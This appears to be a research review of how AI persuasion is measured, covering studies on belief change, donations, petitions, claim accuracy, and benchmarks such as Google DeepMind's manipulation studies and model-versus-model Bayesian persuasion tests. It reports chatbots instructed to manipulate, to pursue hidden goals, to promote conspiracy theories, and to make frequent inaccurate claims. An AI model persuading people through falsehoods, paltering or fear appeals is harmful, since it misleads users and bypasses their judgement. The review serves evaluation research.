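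How long a belief change lasts is a poor measure of its importance when people are about to make a decision. An effect that vanishes within a week can swing an election if the conversation takes place the day before the vote. Some lasting changes, such as a change of mind about whether cats make better pets than dogs, have no political consequences.

A follow-up also doesn't show whether a belief would survive a good counterargument. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, one person's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the correction came immediately,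 from researchers who admitted to the deception. A rival campaign trying to undo the same damage weeks later would probably be less successful.

### Crossing a decision point

A belief change crosses a decision point when it is enough to change a choice, such as which candidate to vote for. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Regression to the mean probably explains some of these conversions, but it should affect the AI and human groups alike, so the gap between them is better evidence of persuasion than the 48%.

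Voting plans are closer to a real decision than stated beliefs are. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that an AI raised planned votes for Poilievre's party by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when they told it to avoid facts and evidence.

If this is the only standard, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts but someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't. Yet the second person may stop donating to the other side, and the next conversation could win them over. The standard also makes sense only if people have a decision to make, and nobody in Britain was about to vote on the ten policies that the persuaders argued for.

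### Donations

People's actions are the most direct evidence that persuasion matters outside a survey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and tests persuasion's effects on both opinions and donations. In its first three experiments, people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
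|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This training did not detectably improve their results.

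The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Some participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

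The AI therefore raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly range from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

A donation is only a rough guide to a vote. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts, which were about 13 pence higher among those who gave. Votes don't vary in size, so the 6-point difference is the better comparison. Participants were also giving away money they had just received, moments after the conversation, to a charity that no political party opposes, whereas voters usually have days or weeks to hear from the other side. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months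 later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

The comparison may also be unfair to the canvassers, who could not use their voices or faces. It shows that AI is better at raising money by text, which is relevant to campaigns that text voters but less relevant to campaigns that knock on doors.

### Petitions and posts

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured a more political action. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by more in the second.

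The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the best at getting signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. Signing rose by about 12 points with information and 13 with the other instructions. In the second experiment, giving information raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. The most effective strategy, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose among all the others, which included having people make a concrete plan to act and having them imagine the regret of not acting.

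The lack of correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The direct comparison between information and other approaches is better evidence that using an opinion score can lead to picking the wrong chatbot.

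Changes in belief also did not always bring similar changes in what people would post in the last conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. The 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Results for xAI's Grok 4 were similar.

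Perhaps people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in public. If so, changes in belief overstate how far AI-promoted falsehoods would spread from person to person. But this caution would not keep those falsehoods from influencing an election, because people vote in secret and don't have to defend their choices.

Actions are also an imperfect measure of persuasion. A person who signs a petition may have agreed with it all along, so the signature doesn't show that they changed their mind. Someone who comes to believe that a minority group is dangerous might do nothing about it for years and then vote to expel the group.

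### Answering to please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants answer as they think the researcher wants. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the three-country election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they did not have to guess the aim.

Costello and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that demand effects aren't a serious problem in online experiments, but they did not measure these effects themselves. They also argue that a wish to please would have affected belief and sharing equally, whereas the AI mainly changed belief when it promoted a theory. This is some evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a participant might politely agree with the AI and still be unwilling to say they would repeat the claim in public.

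Experiments with warnings give a better argument that people didn't change their answers mainly to please researchers. If they had, telling them what the AI was trying to do should have increased its effect. In the British and American experiments described earlier, warnings about persuasion cut the effect roughly in half. A wish to please the researchers also makes it hard to explain why AI persuaded people more than humans did, since participants had as much reason to please them in either case.

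*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that opinion changes lasting for months also suggest that demand effects aren't the whole story. Some of the initial change could still be politeness. If 3 of the 12.9 points were politeness, the real effect would have been 9.9 points, and the 1.9 points that remained would be 19% of it instead of 15%. Demand effects can therefore make persuasion look larger and less durable than it is.

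Donations and signatures are less prone to this problem because they take money or effort, but people may still give 20 pence to look generous to the researchers.

### Accuracy

The accuracy standard is whether persuasion leaves people with truer beliefs. Researchers usually measure whether the AI's individual claims are true, which is easier. Persuasive chatbots do badly on that measure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive version would therefore make about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 for the average chatbot, but it would also make about 15.5 accurate ones, compared with 4.7.

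The falsehoods may be a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. One training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

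Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Telling the AI to be truthful helps more. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before. Part of the improvement came from the AI failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it argued against it instead. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

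Even when the truthful AI did argue for a theory, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard version's. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a tactic the researchers call paltering. Such a chatbot would score well for accuracy on a benchmark that checked each claim separately.

Checking instead whether the final belief is true would solve this problem, but it would miss cases where a chatbot frightens someone into believing something true. This bypasses the person's judgement, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as a harm in itself.

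### Comparing AI with deliberation

Many political questions have no correct answer against which to judge a change in belief. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose in *DeliberationBench* to compare AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers ask for their opinions before and after. The idea is that people who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

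The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models or, in the control group, chat about travel. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The AI models acted as discussion partners and were not trying to persuade. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

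This is mildly reassuring, but people can move in the same direction as the citizens in a poll for unsound reasons. Suppose those citizens become more supportive of nuclear power after an expert explains how modern plants store waste. A chatbot that falsely says no nuclear plant has ever had an accident might move people the same way and get the same score. Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI may change minds in a different way from deliberation, and that a chatbot with better information than the poll's experts could rightly move people the other way and then score worse.

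A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the change. If a chatbot moved opinion three times as far as the poll did on every proposal, the correlation would still be perfect. All six models were ordinary assistants with similar effects, so the experiment can't show whether the benchmark would detect a manipulative one. More than half of the proposals (34 of 65) were about how chatbots should behave, which limits what the results show about other political issues.

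The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but did not narrow after conversations with AI. Individual opinions became more spread out after the AI conversations, though not detectably more than in the control group. The researchers suggest that the AI may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

### When supporters become more certain

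If AI tells people what they want to hear, much of its influence may be to reinforce views they already hold. Persuasion scores miss much of this because people who already agree strongly have little room to move up the scale (a ceiling effect).

Reinforcing an existing belief is often harmless. A person who already supports protecting trees and becomes slightly more supportive may never act differently. If someone correctly believes that vaccines are safe, greater confidence is an improvement.

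Persuasion matters more when people are close to acting. In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it affected opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but affected signing mainly among those who did. Their checks suggest that a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference. The same pattern would be welcome in a campaign against child poverty but frightening in a group considering violence.

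The evidence on turnout is less consistent. Conversations with an AI made supporters of both American candidates more likely to say they would vote. But in the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, neither candidate's supporters were detectably more likely to say they would vote after talking with an AI that backed their candidate than with one that backed the opponent.

Reinforcement can also make a false belief harder to correct. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's confidence in a false claim from 90% to 99%, a change of only 9 points, and they then see evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. A Bayesian at 90% would fall to 50%, but one at 99% would fall only to about 92%. Most of the harm would appear only after the person sees the contrary evidence, so a survey taken immediately after the conversation wouldn't measure it.

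The conspiracy experiments mostly didn't test this danger. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about a theory, so their results don't show how much more certain an AI could make someone who already believes it.

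## What current persuasion benchmarks score

Researchers use persuasion benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare AI models and to judge how dangerous they are. In some benchmarks, people rate how persuasive a text seems. Others measure people's opinions before and after a single message or a live conversation, and a few also test for manipulation. In some tests, another AI model replaces the human audience.

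| Kind of benchmark | Whose priors | Whose identity | How much attention | What outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of a text | The raters', which the score ignores | The raters', which the score ignores | Paid raters read the text | A judgement about the text |
| Single message | Paid participants', through a question beforehand | Paid participants', which the score ignores | One message in a paid survey | Change in agreement |
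| Live conversation (seven-model comparison) | A mixed audience in one study, only opponents in the other | Paid participants', with no results by party | About seven turns | Agreement straight afterwards |
| Manipulation studies (Google DeepMind) | Opponents and everyone else, scored separately | People in three countries, with no results by party | At least five exchanges | Changing sides, growing more certain, committing money |
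| Simulated audience | A model's default or assigned opinion | A role in a prompt, or none | The model processes every word | A generated answer |

### Ratings of how persuasive a text seems

The simplest test is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings in 2024 when it classed its o1 model as a "medium" risk for political persuasion.

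Readers can rate a text highly without changing their minds. A supporter of a sugar tax may think an argument for it is excellent and hold exactly the same view as before, while an opponent may call the argument weak but become slightly less sure of their own view.

Ratings are also a poor guide to which of two messages works better. In a 2018 review by O'Keefe of 151 pairs of messages, the message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in only 58% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

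A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, seems to contradict this. It found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, and concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns. But that correlation compares people, whereas a benchmark has to compare messages. In this invented example, two people read text A and two others read text B:

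| Reader | Rating out of 10 | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Text A, open-minded reader | 9 | 8 points |
| Text A, sceptical reader | 5 | 2 points |
| Text B, open-minded reader | 8 | 10 points |
| Text B, sceptical reader | 4 | 4 points |

Across the four readers, ratings and opinion change have a correlation of 0.84, because open-minded people give higher ratings and also change their opinions more. But text A has the higher average rating (7 against 6), while text B changes opinions more (7 points against 5), so a developer who relied on the ratings would pick the less persuasive text.

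### One message, with questions before and after

Anthropic's 2024 test measured opinion change directly. Participants rated their support for a claim, such as "College athletes should not be paid salaries", then read an argument by a person or an AI and rated their support again. Comparing the two ratings takes into account what each participant already believed, which a rating of the text does not.

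*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* accepts that Anthropic's test measured real persuasion but raises two problems with its comparison of AI and human writers. Repeat participants were much more common among those who read human arguments. Anthropic also compared the writers across all the claims together rather than claim by claim. If more of the AI's readers got claims on which opinions move easily, the AI would look more persuasive even if its arguments were no better.

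A single message also gives readers no chance to object, so the test can't measure how well a model answers objections. It is a better test of leaflets and social media posts than of chatbots.

### Seven models in conversation

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models in live conversations. Their two studies had 19,145 participants, all from Prolific.

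The first study, in August 2025, tested GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12,988 participants. The chatbots argued on two issues, supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, as in the researchers' earlier experiments, and opposing a rise in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Control groups mostly watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale. The researchers also calculated a binary score for whether someone supports a position, counting neutral answers as no support.

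On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. On the minimum wage, they raised it by 13.6 points, but a technical fault meant that participants saw a blank page instead of the campaign video. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier study, which fell to 5.9 when they adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The adjusted estimate has a standard error of 0.8 points, half that of the original, which is odd because this kind of adjustment usually makes an estimate less precise. The chatbots' effect was also larger than the unadjusted estimate.

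People also spent more time with the chatbots. The college fees video lasted 43 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, which would take two or three minutes to read. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from this extra attention. Outside a survey, a campaign would have to attract that attention itself.

The second study, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. As in the first study, the researchers told half the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to persuade with information, using the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

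| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The researchers conclude that Claude is the most persuasive model and Grok the least, but GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points. The first study's estimates were more precise, and GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction there (12.7 points against 17.1). A benchmark that gives every model the same instruction can therefore badly underestimate how persuasive some of them are.

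To find out why, the researchers had AI models identify ten persuasion strategies and rate 4,790 conversations for each. Opinions moved furthest in conversations where the chatbot suggested taking action, such as phoning a state representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often when told only to persuade. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change, while arguing with the participant was associated with smaller changes. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person already seems convinced, and argue more with someone who won't change their mind.

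### When everyone has to take a side

In the second study, participants had to say whether they were for or against the policy, with no neutral option, and the chatbot then argued against their answer. No participant agreed with the chatbot at the start, so the binary score is close to a persuasion rate and isn't diluted by people who already agreed. The score can't show whether the chatbot would have made such people more certain.

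Removing the neutral option also means counting some undecided people as opponents. Suppose that in a group of 100, 30 people are firmly against a policy, 30 are firmly for it and 40 have no view. If the undecided people have to choose and 20 pick each side, the group appears to have 50 opponents. If a chatbot arguing for the policy then wins over 10 of the 20 undecided people counted as opponents but none of the 30 real opponents, its score for converting opponents is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

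The results for Grok 4, the only model in both studies, show how hard it is to compare scores from different audiences. On college fees, it gained 18.8 points in the first study, whose audience included people who already supported the policy, and 19.1 in the second, where everyone had said they opposed it. Removing supporters should have raised the score considerably. If a third of the first audience already agreed, for example, Grok converted about 28% of the rest, compared with 19% in the second study. Perhaps the first audience included undecided people who were easy to win over, while some undecided people in the second study had said they were in favour and so heard the opposite argument. The samples also differed in other ways, such as age.

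The effects in the second study depended heavily on which side the chatbot argued. These are simple averages of the four models' results:

| What the chatbot argued | Binary score | Change on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| For lower college fees | 24.6 percentage points | 0.73 |
| Against lower college fees | 6.6 percentage points | 0.24 |
| For a higher minimum wage | 16.5 percentage points | 0.43 |
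| Against a higher minimum wage | 13.5 percentage points | 0.64 |

The researchers report that all the models were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. The binary score supports this on both college fees and the minimum wage. The full scale supports it on college fees, but on the minimum wage people moved further when the chatbot argued for the Republican position. Many participants strongly supported a higher minimum wage, and someone who goes from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" moves a full point on the scale without changing sides. The reversal is less certain than the gap on college fees because few participants opposed a higher minimum wage.

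Each person heard the case against their existing view rather than a randomly assigned side, so the people who heard the Democratic case differed from those who heard the Republican case. The models may argue better for Democratic policies, or opponents of these policies may be easier to persuade. The researchers add that the conservatives who sign up to Prolific may be unusual and that the pattern may be specific to these two issues. Randomly assigning people with the same prior to hear either side could separate the models' skill from the audience's openness to persuasion, though some people would then hear arguments for what they already believe.

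The mix of priors in an audience can change which model ranks first. On college fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted 31.4% of opponents and GPT-5 converted 22.5%, but among supporters GPT-5 converted 9.1% and Claude 7.1%. In an audience with equal numbers of each, Claude would lead by 19.3% to 15.8%. With nine supporters for every opponent, GPT-5 would lead by 10.4% to 9.5%, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

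The study is less informative about identity. The researchers asked about party, ideology and opinions of Trump and Kamala Harris, but their published results group people only by their view of the policy. Republicans who favour a higher minimum wage are therefore grouped with Democrats who also favour it, even if the two reacted differently to the same chatbot.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

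Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, how to split an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two health supplements to choose. The funds and supplements were fictitious. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive or make things up. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

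The researchers counted opponents of the model's position as persuaded if their answer crossed 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted as persuaded if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. This accounts for how little room committed supporters have to move, but it makes the score very sensitive to noise near the ends. A supporter who goes from 98 to 99 passes, while one who goes from 52 to 75 narrowly fails.

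The study reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of people who did each thing:

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the model's side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
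| Agreed to donate to a policy group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some of a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. The health cards may have been harder to beat, since they were written as reviews by other users and changed more minds than the policy or finance cards did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. A score on one subject is therefore a poor guide to the score on another. Results differed by country too, especially between India and the other two countries.

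Telling the model to manipulate made its replies more manipulative but usually not much more effective. In the policy studies, another AI model checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the model that wasn't. Yet almost the same share of people changed their minds about policy with each model. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, although the model may have used these tactics when other arguments were failing.

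The AI judge may not have measured manipulation well, because it was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of harder cases. An evaluation that relied on its counts could classify a heated argument as manipulation or miss a subtle attempt.

### Persuading a Bayesian audience

Recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model try to persuade another. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built such a test on Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In it, a sender chooses what information to reveal, and a receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and makes a decision.

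Suppose a city council will approve a traffic charge only if it thinks the charge is at least 50% likely to work, and it starts out thinking the likelihood is 30%. A lobbyist who gives the council no evidence won't get approval. If the lobbyist commissions a perfect trial and publishes the result, the council will approve the charge 30% of the time.

The lobbyist can do better with a lenient trial. Suppose the trial always succeeds if the charge works, and succeeds three times in seven if it doesn't. The lobbyist promises in advance to publish the result, and the council knows how lenient the trial is. The trial will succeed 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). A success raises the council's confidence that the charge works to 50% (0.3 / 0.6), so the council approves it. A failure lowers that confidence to zero.

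The lobbyist now gets approval 60% of the time without deceiving anyone, but the council's average belief afterwards is still 30% (60% × 50% + 40% × 0%). A benchmark that measured only the average change in belief would score this very effective lobbyist at zero.

The council's prior limits what the lobbyist can achieve. If the council started at 10%, the best possible trial would win approval only 20% of the time. If the council started at 60%, it would approve the charge anyway, and the lobbyist would do best to reveal nothing.

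In Cheng and You's test, one model argues for a claim and another rates its support on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The score is the average change in that rating. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model they tested, moved its audience by 1.27 points over three rounds. If the seven points are evenly spaced in belief, a Bayesian who understands how the persuader chooses its evidence would move by less than one point on average, and only because of rounding. The audience model was therefore probably not the rational receiver that the theory assumes, and Cheng and You accept that language models fall short of this ideal.

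DeepSeek-R1's score also depended heavily on which model it was trying to persuade:

| Audience model | Change after one message | Change after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

With one message, the same persuader scored more than six times as high when the audience model was Mistral as when it was Llama. Cheng and You had 149 of the conversations reviewed by 45 people, who generally found the audience model's changes of mind reasonable. But the reviewers could find a change of mind reasonable even if the same argument wouldn't have persuaded them.

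Researchers can also use such a test to train models to persuade. A small Llama model's three-round score rose from 0.21 to 0.38 after Cheng and You rewarded it for changing the audience model's answers. The Llama model also became more persuasive to the two other audience models, but Cheng and You did not test whether it became more persuasive to people.

### Do models change their minds like people?

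*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. They asked eight models to play the poster and judge whether each reply would change their view.

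The eight models agreed only slightly with the human posters about which replies had earned a delta. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Since half the replies had earned a delta, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed more with one another than with the posters, so averaging several models may just reinforce their shared errors.

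People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced material not in the original post, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to it. Models also gave emotional appeals less weight than people did.

The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The models processed every reply, but a reply may lack a delta because the poster never read it, so some of the disagreement may reflect human inattention. ChangeMyView posters may also be more open to persuasion than most voters, because they have asked people to challenge them.

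A better simulation may be possible. Moore and colleagues built a simulated person that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge rated how human its conversations seemed, giving it 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary language models playing the same role. This shows that the judge couldn't tell the simulation from people, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting how much a particular person's beliefs will change. Models also ranked differently for persuasiveness depending on the simulated audience.

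When the audience is a model, its prior is either an opinion the researchers assign to it or one its training makes it likely to express. A person who opposes immigration may have held that view for years and have friends who share it, but a model told to oppose immigration has only the instruction. The model also has no party loyalty. Researchers can tell it to answer as a Republican, but Chen, Chen and Li cite earlier work in which models' own political leanings overrode their assigned perspectives.

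Simulated users may also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with models playing users of varying expertise and resistance, the share of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for persuaders instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for those that weren't. They think this is probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation. But they note that researchers can prompt the persuader more aggressively when no people are involved, so the switch to simulated users may not explain the whole increase.

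### What developers and regulators do with the scores

OpenAI once included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. In the first version, OpenAI graded persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats each from "low" to "critical". Cheng and You note that GPT-4o's rating for persuasion was "medium".

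In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, under which a higher persuasion score could have changed a model's risk rating. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, none of which depend on a persuasion score.

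The updated framework prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. Most of its measured effect fades within months, and its harm depends on how many people a message reaches. But a stolen election can be hard to remedy even if voters' opinions later revert.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion wasn't even on OpenAI's new list of risks for further research, and that similar frameworks at other AI companies also left it out. Anthropic, whose equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, had already published a persuasion test, but running a test doesn't commit a company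 to act on the result.

OpenAI still uses its framework for other dangers. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, included results on harmful manipulation in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind those results and also reported how often the model used manipulative tactics. A score based only on whether people changed their minds would miss manipulation that fails to persuade.

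According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Researchers can't ethically inflict such harm on participants, so DeepMind's studies used small sums of money and fictitious products. To use these results under Article 5, a regulator would still have to show that the same behaviour was likely to cause significant harm outside the experiment.

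## Designing an evaluation that accounts for priors

To make a persuasion score useful beyond the people tested, researchers need to record what participants believed before the conversation and estimate effects separately for opponents, undecided people and supporters. To judge risk, they also need to estimate how many people in each group would ever have such a conversation. Most of these steps cost money, and some make the results less accurate.

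### Asking before the conversation

Political scientists have often avoided asking the same question twice, because people might repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or might work out what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this worry in six studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Asking beforehand tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards, with much more precision.

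A larger test by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, was less reassuring. They ran six short experiments with 13,163 Americans, including one that told people foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. Asking for people's views before giving them the information, as well as after, roughly halved the standard errors but also shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Leaving more space between the two questions, a common precaution, didn't help.

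Whether asking first makes the estimate more accurate depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, and a small study that asks only afterwards has a standard error of 3 points. If asking first cuts that to 1.5 but makes the estimate 2 points too low on average, the typical error is about 2.5 points, slightly better than 3. In a study large enough to have a standard error of 1 point when asking only afterwards, asking first raises the typical error from 1 point to about 2.1.

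The biggest chatbot experiments also ask participants for their views before the conversation. If this reduced the measured effect by 20%, as in Jordan and colleagues' study, the average effect of 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found would have been nearly 12 without the earlier question. But Jordan and colleagues tested brief messages and reworded questions, so nobody knows whether the effect of a nine-minute conversation shrinks as much.

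Researchers need to ask participants for their views before trying to persuade them, because that is the only way to know who was an opponent at the start. To check whether asking shrinks the measured effect, researchers can skip the question for a random fifth of participants and compare the average effect in that fifth with the average among the rest. The participants who weren't asked can't be included in results broken down by prior view.

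A rating alone also doesn't show how firmly someone holds a view. Two people might both rate a policy at 30 out of 100, one after hearing two arguments about it and the other after twenty. If both then hear a new argument that would justify a rating of 100 on its own, and they give every argument equal weight, the first person moves to 53 and the second only to 33. A question such as "How likely are you to change your mind about this?" could help tell them apart, and takes a few seconds.

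Researchers should also ask participants about their party, their trust in the chatbot and its perceived slant before the conversation. For factual claims, asking participants for the probability that the claim is true also lets researchers calculate a log-odds shift.

### Assigning people within groups

Once researchers know who the opponents, undecided people and supporters are, they can randomly assign half of each group to the persuasive conversation and half to the control. This prevents an unlucky draw from putting most of the opponents in the same condition. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* cites earlier research showing that this kind of assignment is unlikely to hurt precision and can greatly improve it. It adds that the expected gain depends on the design not reducing the number of participants, which it might do if a long opening questionnaire drives people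 away.

In a large study that already adjusts for people's first answers, splitting opponents evenly between conditions will usually bring only a small gain. If chance put 60 of 100 opponents in one condition and 40 in the other, the estimate for opponents would be about 2% less precise than with an even split.

Sorting people by their prior opinion before the study helps control how many of each group take part. If 10% of the public is undecided, an ordinary sample of 3,000 includes about 300 undecided people. A researcher who wants 1,000 of them has to screen about 10,000 people, and that screening may be the largest cost of the design.

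### Which side the chatbot argues

Researchers can have a chatbot argue against whatever each participant believes, or they can choose its side at random. The first design measures how well the chatbot persuades people who disagree with it. Every conversation contributes to that measurement, so the design is an efficient way to compare models. But it can't show whether the chatbot makes people who already agree with it more certain, and it can't separate the model's skill from the audience's openness to persuasion. The second of the two studies comparing seven models had both limitations.

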